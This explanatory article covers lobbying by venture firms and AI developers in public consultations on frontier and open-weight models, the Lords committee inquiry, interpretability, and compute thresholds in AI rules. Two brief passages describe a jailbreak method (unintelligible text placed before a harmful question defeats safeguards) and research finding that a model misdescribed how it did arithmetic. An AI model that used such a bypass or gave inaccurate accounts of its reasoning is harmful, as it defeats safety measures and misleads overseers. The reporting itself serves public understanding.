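# Venture capital and industry lobbying in consultations on frontier and open-weight AI models

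## Public consultations on AI models and who answers them

A public consultation is a formal request by a public body for outside evidence or views before it makes a decision. Governments have relied on consultations in setting policy on advanced artificial intelligence, partly because developers hold most of the relevant facts, such as how they train a model, what it costs them and what it did in testing. Since 2023, agencies and parliamentary committees in Britain, the United States and the European Union have asked whether to regulate the most capable models and whether to restrict models that anyone can download. Respondents include AI developers, chip makers, investors, academics, campaign groups and private citizens. One American request issued in February 2025 drew 10,068 responses, according to NITRD (2025), the federal computing-research office that collected them.

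### The models

A large AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that together determine what the model produces for a given input. Developers set the weights through training, which means running a huge number of examples through the model on specialised chips and adjusting the weights slightly each time to improve the outputs. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. Inference means running the finished model to produce answers. Training costs a large sum up front, while inference adds a small cost each time someone uses the model. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on a narrow set of examples, at a small fraction of the original training cost.

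A frontier model is a general model at or near the highest capability reached so far. That level rises over time, so officials who want to regulate frontier models need something they can measure, and they usually pick a threshold of training compute, spending or revenue above which a rule applies. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists several tests in the export controls that China's government proposed in October 2026, including 10 to the power 26 operations of training compute, two trillion parameters, and a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards.

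The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access through its own service or chosen hosts. With an open-weight model, anyone may download, run and modify the weights, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Many submissions use "open source" to mean only that the weights are available. Users of an open-weight model pay only for computing, and no supplier can cut them off. The developer cannot recall the model, monitor its use, or stop people from fine-tuning away its refusals. Nearly every argument about open weights starts from one of these facts.

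Openness is also a matter of degree. In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, acknowledged that "wide availability" had no agreed meaning. Its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, asked whether weights should count as widely available once 10,000 entities have them, or a million.

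### What the body must do with the answers

American agencies make most of their binding rules by notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and anyone may send in data, views or arguments. The agency considers them and publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. Commenters have leverage because the agency must consider and respond to significant comments, a duty the US Supreme Court restated in 2015 in *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n*. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress on the law, cites one appeals court's definition of a significant comment as one that raises a relevant point and would, if adopted, require a change in the proposed rule. An agency must respond to even a single well-supported objection, though it need not answer form letters individually.

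Courts can then review whether the agency examined the relevant data and gave a reasoned explanation for its choice, though not whether the rule is wise. They can set a rule aside as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem. In 1993 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, observed that courts had "not infrequently" sent rules back over failings such as inadequate responses to comments. A company's comment therefore lays the groundwork for a lawsuit as well as trying to persuade the agency, which helps explain why lawyers write so many of them.

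Little regulation of frontier models has gone through this procedure. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024. It would have required frontier developers to report every quarter on their training plans, who held the model weights and how they were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. Comments closed a month later. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal on 20 January 2025, before the Bureau had finalised the rule.

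The Congressional Research Service lists exceptions to the procedure for military and foreign affairs functions, and for cases where an agency can show "good cause". An agency with good cause can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. The Bureau used an interim final rule on 16 November 2026 to control remote access to advanced chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

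The government can restrict a model without consulting the public by sending an order to a single company. In a letter on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its new models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not separate out foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports that the letter came after a US company warned senior officials of a way round the models' safeguards. Nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. One of the most drastic American measures yet against a frontier model therefore had no public comment period, and any outside influence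 on it was private.

An agency that issues a request for information has no duty to reply to the comments it receives. It has not proposed a rule, so a respondent such as a safety group has nothing to challenge in court if officials ignore its evidence. The terms of the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), published on behalf of the White House science office, are fairly typical. Respondents could send up to fifteen pages on almost any AI topic. The government promised to take the comments "into consideration", and each respondent had to agree that officials might reuse the contents without attribution. NITRD later announced that the same comments would also inform a separate research strategy. Federal policy can therefore include a company's wording without showing where it came from.

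The officials who drafted that notice had also settled part of the question in advance. They wanted ideas to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance", and they said the revoked Biden order had hampered private innovation. NTIA's 2024 request for comment was legally much the same, because the answers fed a report to the President and not a rule. But NTIA asked more neutral questions, including how the risks of open weights compare with those of closed models and ordinary software, and how long open models take to match closed ones.

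In Britain much of the public evidence has gone to Parliament. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee opened an inquiry in July 2023 with *How will AI large language models shape the future* (2023), a call for evidence on the technology behind chatbots. Written submissions closed on 5 September. UK Parliament's inquiry page, *Large language models*, lists the witnesses the committee questioned that November, including four regulators, the responsible minister, and executives from Meta, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Hugging Face (a company that hosts open models).

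Such a committee cannot make rules. It writes a report, and the government has a duty to respond to that report but not to individual witnesses. Under the 2017 edition of the House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders*, ministers have undertaken to respond in writing, if possible within two months, and the House of Commons gives the same period in its guidance for witnesses. The committee can summon people as a last resort, but it cannot compel anyone outside British jurisdiction, presumably including most of the senior staff of the American laboratories. A witness can hope that the committee adopts a claim, because ministers then have to deal with it. The process is also slow. The committee published its report in February 2024, and the debate recorded in Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) took place on 21 November.

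The European Union involved respondents more closely in drafting than anyone else did. Its AI Act of 2024 puts duties on providers of general-purpose models and leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. The European Commission received almost 430 submissions to an opening consultation, and nearly 1,000 participants attended the online kick-off on 30 September 2024. Independent experts led four working groups as chairs and vice-chairs. They wrote the first draft with support from the Commission's AI Office, according to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*. Participants sent back 354 written comments, questioned the chairs in meetings and then saw two more drafts. The final text was due in May 2025 and came out in July.

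Joint drafting lets respondents discuss the wording while it is still changing, which is worth more than a right of reply. The code is voluntary, however. Signatories get what the Commission calls a "reduced administrative burden", as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, but Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* explains that signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The big developers have particular influence over the drafters because a code that those developers refuse to sign is not much use.

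Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, interviewed insiders, read lobbying papers and concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages", Euronews (2025) reported in April. In June the groups announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest among consultancies hired by the European Commission, according to Euronews (2025). Tech Policy Press's commentary *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* adds that leading US providers had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. The critics are campaigners, and they are concerned about regulatory capture, meaning regulation shaped to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, against the public interest. The Commission itself confirms some of what they describe, since it lists separate workshops for providers. Those workshops can be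 defended on the ground that the people who must carry out a rule know what is feasible, but exclusive access to a draft is harder to defend.

### How a venture fund earns its money

Venture capital firms are the least obvious respondents, since they neither build models nor regulate them. A venture firm raises a fund from outside investors, such as pension funds and university endowments, and buys shares in young companies. It sells the shares years later, when the start-up is bought by a larger company or lists on a stock exchange. The firm typically charges its investors about 2 per cent of the fund each year and keeps about 20 per cent of the profit, known as "carried interest". If a $1 billion fund returns $3 billion, the firm takes about $400 million of the $2 billion profit, on top of fees of roughly $20 million a year. If the fund loses money, the outside investors bear most of the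 loss. Since many start-ups fail, the profit tends to come from the few holdings whose value multiplies, so a venture firm will care a great deal about anything that might limit how much those holdings gain.

Rules on AI models can reduce the value of a venture capital fund's holdings. A start-up that builds its product on a free open-weight model has lower costs than one that pays a closed laboratory for every query, so limits on open weights raise costs across a fund's portfolio. A start-up that trains its own large model may have to test it, report on it and delay its release. An acquirer will pay less for a company whose next product might need a licence. Because share prices reflect expected profits, a proposed rule can reduce the value of a fund's holdings years before it takes effect.

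Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a large Californian venture firm, openly declares its financial interest in AI. Its December 2025 submission on federal science policy, *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness*, opens by stating that the firm manages "pooled vehicles which hold investments in numerous AI development firms". The submission also describes the firm as a leading investor in start-ups and open-source AI developers. Its requests fit those holdings. The firm asked for federal funding for research on open-source models, a public cluster of about 10,000 advanced chips that start-ups could use cheaply, and studies of what rules would cost start-ups before the government imposes them.

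The firm calls start-ups "Little Tech". It argued that well-resourced incumbents absorb compliance costs more easily, and that closed ecosystems entrench those incumbents by making it expensive to switch supplier. It gave no figures for either claim. The firm led a 2023 funding round for Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, but has reportedly also bought shares in OpenAI, whose main products are closed.

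### Who gains and who loses

In July 2026, while Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta led an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open releases. The number of signatories grew from 25 companies to more than 270 in two weeks, according to the newsletter AI Central. They included chip makers, cloud providers and venture firms. A separate letter on behalf of 179 start-ups described access to foreign open-weight models as necessary for their commercial survival. Most of the big backers had business interests in open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*; Microsoft and Google, for example, sell access to them.

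OpenAI signed after a few days and Anthropic did not. The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that both companies were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, whose low prices put pressure on their own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He asked for tighter export controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. AI Central points out that these proposals fit Anthropic's commercial position. That seems right, though the tests would apply to Anthropic too.

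Companies that only use AI also have a stake in these consultations. The US government had just switched off two American models for most of the world, and it could not do the same to a model that a company outside the United States had downloaded.

The table lists material stakes, which are at best a rough guide to positions. In *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic wants an agency with the power to block a release, while OpenAI, which sells a similar product, has not addressed whether the government's testing body should have that power. Many companies also belong in several rows. Google, for example, trains closed models, releases the open Gemma series, rents out computing and designs chips.

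| Participant | Limits on open weights | Duties on frontier developers (testing, reporting, audits) |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-model laboratories | Gain relief from cheap rivals. Lose if the limits reach open models of their own. | Lose time and money, and must disclose more. Gain if smaller rivals cannot afford the same, or if customers prefer tested models. |
| Open-model laboratories | Lose their main route to users. | Bear the same costs, and cannot monitor or recall a model after release. Gain if a passed test settles doubts about openness. |
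| Chip makers | Lose buyers who run downloaded models on their own hardware. | Lose sales if the duties slow the training of larger models. |
| Cloud providers | Lose income from hosting open models. Gain if they have special rights to sell a closed one. | Lose if they must report on large computing clusters. Gain customers who want help with compliance. |
| Venture funds | Lose on holdings that release open models or build on them. Gain on any stakes in closed laboratories. | Lose if a holding may grow past the threshold. Gain if the threshold spares start-ups and burdens incumbents. |
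| Start-ups | Lose a cheap input and a bargaining counter against closed suppliers. | Often fall below the threshold, but pay more if suppliers pass costs on. |
| Companies that use AI | Lose a cheaper option that keeps data on their own machines. Gain some protection from insecure models. | Pay through prices and later releases. Gain test results that they could not produce themselves. |
| Safety groups | Gain a policy that some of them have sought. Lose weights that their researchers study. | Gain information, influence and sometimes paid work as evaluators. Lose if a weak law takes the pressure off. |

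Safety groups have no investments at stake in the outcome, but many depend on donors who already regard advanced AI as a grave danger. A group that came to think the risk was small might struggle to raise money. It would also suffer little if a rule delayed a useful medicine, much as a venture fund would suffer little if a model helped someone cause an epidemic.

A respondent's claim can be true even if the respondent has an interest in the outcome. A firm that owns shares in fifty AI start-ups has seen their legal bills, and may know more than any official about what a reporting duty costs. Someone who has spent ten years worrying about engineered pathogens may likewise know more about them than the laboratory that wants to release a model. Readers can use a respondent's interest to decide which claims to check first and to work out which facts the respondent had a reason to leave out.

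### Main consultations and disputes, 2023 to 2026

- 7 July 2023: the Lords Communications and Digital Committee calls for evidence on large language models.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which requires reports from frontier developers and a consultation on open weights.
- February 2024: NTIA requests comment on open-weight models.
- 30 July 2024: the EU's AI Office invites participants to help draw up the code of practice.
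- 11 September 2024: the Bureau of Industry and Security proposes quarterly reporting by frontier developers.
- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a Californian bill on safety duties for frontier developers.
- 6 February 2025: the White House science office asks for ideas for an AI Action Plan, with a deadline of 15 March.
- 1 July 2025: the US Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
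- 10 July 2025: the European Commission publishes the final code of practice.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a narrower Californian law on transparency by frontier developers.
- 2 June 2026: a US executive order sets up voluntary cooperation between government and industry on frontier releases.
- 12 June 2026: the Commerce Department restricts Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by letter.
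- 22 to 27 July 2026: start-ups, the Nvidia-led coalition and Anthropic publish rival positions on open weights.
- September 2026: Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" sharpens a dispute over whether to slow frontier development.
- 16 October 2026: China proposes export controls on advanced models, takes comments until 15 November, and requires exporters to register at once, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).
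- 16 November 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security issues its interim final rule on remote access to chips.

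## A venture firm's claim that AI models are no longer opaque

The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz sent a written submission to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry into large language models but did not appear in person. The inquiry's report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), draws on 41 expert witnesses and over 900 pages of written evidence. One sentence of the firm's submission dealt with the "black box" problem, which is that nobody can fully explain why an AI model produces a particular output. The firm wrote that advocates of safety rules often raise this problem, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models.

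The claim was false. The same passage appeared in a letter to President Biden that the firm posted on X in November 2023. The signatories included the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist; and John Carmack, a programmer best known for video games. By June 2024 Carmack and Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, had both admitted that the claim was wrong, and Carmack said he had not proofread the letter.

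Andreessen Horowitz seems to have reused some of its American material in *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, its submission to the UK House of Lords. The firm writes that it is no hyperbole to call "America's AI leadership" crucial, then discusses Britain's place in the world and the danger of falling behind China.

If the claim about black boxes were true, anyone who downloaded an open-weight model could look inside it for hidden flaws or dangerous abilities before using it. Governments would have less reason to insist on safety tests, or to worry that nobody can recall a model once it is released.

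### What makes a model opaque

Anyone who has a neural network's weights can inspect every step of its arithmetic. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes a number to the next layer. It is harder to work out what the numbers mean. IBM's *What is black box AI?* explains that developers broadly know how data moves through each layer, but might not know what it means when a certain combination of neurons activates. One neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and a single concept may involve many neurons.

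Publishing a model does not solve the problem of opacity. IBM describes even open-source models as ultimately black boxes, because users still cannot interpret what happens within each layer. Open weights do help outside researchers, who need them to study a model's internals in detail. The firm could accurately have said that open models make the problem easier to work on.

Interpretability researchers try to establish what a network's internal activity represents. In 2023 they had early results, mostly on small or old models. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata, Mossing and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation of what each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, responded to. GPT-4 then tried to predict each neuron's activity from the explanation alone, and the researchers scored how well the predictions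 matched the real activity. The explanations for just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

That October, Bricken, Templeton, Batson and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which tackled the problem of neurons with several meanings. They trained a second network to break down the activity of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, many of which had one recognisable meaning, such as legal language or DNA sequences. The result was important, but the model they studied had a single layer and was tiny compared with any commercial chatbot.

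Researchers have since applied related methods to commercial models, with partial success. Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at particular answers. When the model added 36 and 59, some features estimated the sum while others worked out the last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the addition, it described carrying the one, which shows that a model's own account of its reasoning can be wrong. The tracing method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

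Tools like these can help someone investigate a specific suspicion about a model, but in 2026 there is still no accepted way to determine from the weights everything a model can do or how it will behave in untested situations. The firm's claim would still be false today, though it was much further from the truth in 2023.

### What other witnesses said about opacity

In its original call for evidence, the committee described the black box problem as the difficulty people have in understanding why a model follows a course of action and what it might be able to do next. Its report gives much the same description. For the point that developers cannot always trace how an input leads to an output, the committee cited Sense about Science, a charity, rather than Andreessen Horowitz. The committee thought some improvement in interpretability was highly likely within three years, which was a fair forecast.

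It also warned that if a company connected a model to a water or electricity network and the model suddenly failed, engineers might find the fault extremely difficult to fix. John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at the University of York, compared this with aviation, where designers build software so that engineers can find faults quickly. Engineers found the bug behind Britain's 2014 air traffic control failure within 45 minutes. McDermid did not think this kind of analysis was possible yet for large language models.

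Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, pointed out that nuclear operators have to show how likely a sudden catastrophic failure is, but that AI developers could not. He said people could get past a model's safeguards simply by putting unintelligible text in front of a harmful question.

Both men are academics, and Russell is well known for his concern about advanced AI. But some of the companies said similar things, despite having a commercial reason to be reassuring. OpenAI told the committee that scientific measurement of the risks from frontier systems was "still nascent". Jonas Andrulis, who ran the German developer Aleph Alpha, said it was technically impossible to trace a word or sentence in a model's output back to even a handful of sources. He was answering a question about copyright, where a developer might benefit if nobody can trace the sources. OpenAI's admission is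 more persuasive, because a customer or regulator could hold it against the company.

### Open models, closed models and regulatory capture

The committee ignored the firm's claim about black boxes but used other parts of the submission, citing Andreessen Horowitz in at least nine footnotes. The firm was its only source for the advice that Britain should think carefully before ceding commercial advantage to states that do not share its values. It was one of two sources for the point that academics can no longer afford much of the research on large models, and one of two for the risks of a market dominated by closed models, such as overreliance on a few suppliers.

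The firm's mistake does not refute these arguments, because they do not depend on whether anyone can interpret a neural network. Most universities could not afford the computing. But the mistake is a reason to check the firm's other factual claims more carefully, especially when the committee has no second source.

The committee said that the arguments it heard about open and closed models depended partly on the interests of the people making them, and its examples support this. Moez Draief, managing director of Mozilla.ai, which works with open models, described openness as a "virtuous circle" because it allows more people to experiment. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that openness improved transparency and let a wider community make improvements. Microsoft and Google, which mainly sold access to closed models, said they supported openness in general but that powerful open models posed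 serious security risks and needed more guardrails.

Solaiman was more candid than her company's interest might suggest, telling the committee that it was "frankly impossible" to quantify complex social issues or evaluate them robustly. Andreessen Horowitz could have said something similar about interpretability and still argued for open models.

The most successful request came from Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which releases open models. He said that weak competition policy had left the world with "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers", and asked the government to make open innovation and competition in AI an explicit policy objective. The committee then recommended making market competition an explicit policy objective, but left out open innovation. It said this did not mean backing open models at the expense of closed ones, though it wanted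 rules that would not stifle low-risk open providers.

The committee also agreed with Andreessen Horowitz about regulatory capture, concluding that the danger was "real and growing". The firm had warned against letting large AI companies set up a "government-protected cartel" based on speculative claims about risk. Neil Lawrence, who holds a chair at Cambridge named after DeepMind, saw "a very serious danger of regulatory capture". The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also feared that incumbents would distract officials with improbable risks.

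The committee said capture can result from lobbying, or from officials lacking technical knowledge and relying on a narrow set of private experts. It recommended that departments measure how new policies affect competition, train officials better, and bring in outside critics to challenge policies. These are sensible precautions against a venture firm too, since an official who knew little about neural networks might well have believed that the black box problem was solved. But when the committee quoted the firm on cartels, it identified the firm only as "a venture capital firm" and did not mention which AI companies the firm had invested in.

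The committee looked much harder at the interests of an investor who had joined the government. Ian Hogarth chaired the Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute, and he and his investment platform had invested heavily in companies in the same field. The technology department said he would sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. Members questioned Hogarth in public and the department's top official in private. They found no suggestion of a link between his investments and government policy, but objected that the department had not said enough about how he would deal with the conflicts and had set no deadline for confirming publicly that he had done so. They recommended a public statement within six months of any such appointment.

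### Existential risk and mandatory tests

Andreessen Horowitz was also one of two respondents the committee cited for the view that talk of existential risk, a threat to human life worldwide, distracts from more immediate problems. In its summary, the committee called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated". It thought such a disaster was almost certain not to happen within three years and highly unlikely within ten.

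Witnesses were less united than this suggests. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the developer Cohere, did not see a strong existential risk from large language models. Russell thought they were not on the direct path to superintelligence but "a piece of the puzzle", and he could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to make up for what the models lacked.

The ten-year forecast is hard to reconcile with other parts of the report, where the committee said that leaps in capability were difficult to forecast and that people understood the models poorly. The committee also found no agreed warning signs even for catastrophic risk, such as events that kill more than 1,000 people or cause over £10 billion of damage. These findings are consistent with thinking that human extinction from AI is unlikely, but high confidence about a whole decade requires more evidence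 than the committee had.

The committee nevertheless asked for more regulation of the most powerful models than a reader of its summary on existential risk might expect. It wanted mandatory safety tests for "high-risk, high-impact" models, with the results going to the government. It also wanted to give the government legal powers to suspend a release, order a recall or make websites take a model down.

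The committee reasoned that voluntary promises depend on who runs a company, and OpenAI's boardroom crisis in November 2023 had shown that this could change overnight. The government had no testing agreements with Chinese developers, and it was unclear what it could do if someone released a dangerous model. Large technology companies had led many of the calls for tests, so the committee insisted that the tests should not create undue barriers, particularly for open models. It cited Andreessen Horowitz in saying that a wide range of people should help set the benchmarks.

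When nobody can verify a model by looking inside it, the obvious alternative is to test it, but testers can only observe the behaviour they manage to provoke. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, said AI did not yet have tests to match even the first stage of a clinical trial.

Nathan Benaich, an investor who gave evidence in person, had a different impression of the report. An update to Air Street Press' *AI and the Future of Britain*, published by his venture firm, said that the committee wanted the government to reject "the safety panic + regulatory capture" and urgently upgrade the country's capabilities. That is a fair summary of about half the report, but it leaves out the mandatory tests.

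### The government's reply

Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, replied in April 2024. Donelan (2024) agreed that open-source AI would play an important part in competition and innovation, and promised that any rules for highly capable models would be targeted to limit harm to valuable open-source work. She said that everyone joining the AI Safety Institute's research unit had to declare conflicts of interest. In that part of the reply, she did not respond to the proposals for outside critics, competition metrics or a public statement within six months.

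Donelan was also cautious about mandatory tests. She accepted that some binding measures would eventually be necessary, but said the government would not "rush to regulate" before it understood the risks and how well possible remedies would work. She promised an update by the end of the year on new responsibilities for developers. Her position is reasonable if officials can expect to learn more soon, but weaker if they need access to the models to do so, because a company could withdraw voluntary access at any time.

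Donelan also touched on opacity when she discussed legal liability in her reply. Zoë Webster of BT had told the committee that her company might be accountable for faults in a model when it had "no idea what data it was trained on". Microsoft had argued that developers could not deal with risks from uses they could see little of. Rob Sherman of Meta wanted responsibility at "every level of the chain". The government's early findings were closer to BT's view. Donelan wrote that businesses using AI might be "on the hook" for risks they could not fully understand, because those risks arose while someone else was training the model.

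The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee wrote back and again asked for competition to be an explicit objective, this time in the process for designing and reviewing AI policies. Donelan answered in a letter dated 16 May, according to UK Parliament's list of the inquiry's publications. When the Lords debated the report that November, under a new government, a speaker asked the minister what the government now thought about mandatory tests, according to Hansard.

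### How a committee can check a technical claim

The committee was able to question Benaich in person when he gave evidence on 19 September 2023, alongside people from IBM, BT and a start-up. In the UK Parliament's transcript, he explains that his figures covered everything from providers of large language models to companies that merely had machine learning built into a product, which greatly affects what the figures mean. Andreessen Horowitz gave evidence only in writing, so it was not questioned in this way.

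The committee also had a specialist adviser, Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford who could have spotted the mistake at once. But people with such expertise usually have ties to the field. Wooldridge was a director at the Alan Turing Institute, which gave evidence, and sat on an advisory board for Mind Foundry, a software company that told the committee "ill-conceived and strict regulation" would hamper opportunities. He declared both roles, and agreed with the Institute not to disclose information about the inquiry or do policy work on its main topics while it lasted. One committee member, Lord Kamall, was an unpaid adviser to the Startup Coalition, which also responded to the inquiry.

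Comparing submissions probably did more to protect the committee in this case. Many respondents described the models as hard to understand, so a lone claim that the problem was solved would have stood out. Comparison works less well when most of the experts on a question have the same stake in it, or when only one respondent has the relevant facts, as often happens with the cost of training a model or complying with a rule.

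Parliament publishes written evidence, so outsiders can find mistakes that a committee has missed or passed over, as critics did here. But the committee did not say in its report that the claim was wrong, and anyone who read only the submission would have had no warning. A witness who deliberately misleads a committee may be in contempt of Parliament, but nobody has shown that the firm meant to mislead, and Carmack's remark about proofreading suggests that he was careless. To catch careless claims, a committee could ask respondents to give a source for any technical statement that matters to their case. Here, the clerk could have emailed the firm to ask which advances it meant.

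## Which models a rule covers: thresholds in computing power and money

A rule that requires safety tests for "high-risk, high-impact" models, as the Lords committee wanted, has to define which models those are. Test results are available only after a model has been built. Training compute is easier to use because the developer plans it months ahead, pays for it and can count it. Most rules on frontier models therefore start with a threshold for the number of operations used in training. Several add a threshold in money, mainly to spare smaller companies.

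### How much compute a model takes, and what it costs

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token of training data, it does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition), and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. This gives a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

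Meta trained its open-weight Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold in the EU's AI Act (10^25) and below the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order (10^26).

Suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. On the same assumptions, Llama 3.1-405B would have cost about $53 million, and a run at the EU threshold costs about $14 million. These figures leave out salaries, data and failed experiments. They are also proportional to the rental price, so 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million if chips rented for less than $1.44 an hour.

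### The thresholds in each rule

| Rule or proposal | Training compute (operations) | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | More than 10^26, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None |
| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10^25 | None |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | More than 10^26, or at least 3 × 10^25 spent on fine-tuning a covered model | Compute worth more than $100 million, or more than $10 million for the fine-tuning |
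| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million, for the full set of duties |
| New York's RAISE Act (as amended) | More than 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Anthropic's proposal (2026) | More than 10^25 | Annual AI revenue above $500 million, or more than $1 billion a year spent on AI research and development |

The thresholds in the executive order (Federal Register, 2023) applied only until the Commerce Department set its own, which it then had to update regularly. The order also required reports from anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. Working at 40 per cent of that speed, such a cluster could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days.

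In the EU, Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", and the Act classes such models as posing systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but then it has to make the case itself, on criteria that include benchmark results and the number of business users.

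SB 1047 covered a model only if it exceeded thresholds for both computing power and cost, and the $100 million cost threshold counted only the market price of the computing power. A company could therefore spend far more than that in total without building a covered model. SB 53 replaced the cost threshold with one based on the developer's revenue. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations has some duties, such as reporting serious incidents, but only developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a federal draft bill of June 2026 closely follows the state definitions, but its changes include a revenue threshold for "frontier developers."

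Anthropic (2026) proposed a compute threshold one-tenth of California's. Any company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research can afford a $14 million training run, so in practice the financial threshold determines which companies are covered. Companies can meet that threshold through either spending or revenue, so it would also cover a rich laboratory with no customers. Anthropic wanted a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year. In November 2026, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reported that Anthropic had shared a draft federal bill based on these ideas with members of Congress.

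### What the trade associations told the Commerce Department

In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule and invited comments on its thresholds. The proposal, published in the Federal Register, kept the computing threshold at 10^26 operations, which the Bureau said was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". The Bureau expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, all of them well resourced.

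The Bureau changed the definition of a computing cluster. It narrowed the definition by requiring faster connections between the machines (300 gigabits a second instead of 100), but broadened it by no longer requiring them to be in the same data centre. It also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. A developer who counted this as one operation could have reported a run of 1.9 × 10^26 operations as 0.95 × 10^26 and stayed under the threshold.

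The main trade associations did not ask the Bureau to change the threshold. SIIA (2024), which represents nearly 400 software and information companies, and CCIA (2024), which represents computer and internet companies, both asked the Bureau to ensure that developers count compute in the same way. They recommended the counting principles of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers. CCIA added that the Bureau had not made clear what counted as a "training run". U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) did not discuss the threshold.

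All three associations objected to quarterly reporting. The Bureau had estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year, or 333 hours each for 15 companies, and they said this was much too low. The Chamber said a report would involve the people who run the computing, test the models and forecast customer demand, as well as lawyers. That is plausible, but none of the three offered its own estimate. The Chamber also described 333 hours as the maximum per company, when it is the average if the rule covers 15 companies. With five companies, the same total would be 1,000 hours each.

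SIIA worried about the burden on start-ups, which is hard to reconcile with a threshold that costs about $140 million to reach. Its largest members would exceed any threshold near the frontier, so they had more reason to care about the cost of each report than about the threshold's exact level.

### Whether compute measures danger

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, raised a more fundamental objection in its comments to the Bureau. It called compute "a poor measure of AI model risk" because some models that take a lot of compute are harmless, while some that take less perform better and could be more dangerous. It wanted thresholds based on performance, which would also match draft guidelines from the government's own AI Safety Institute.

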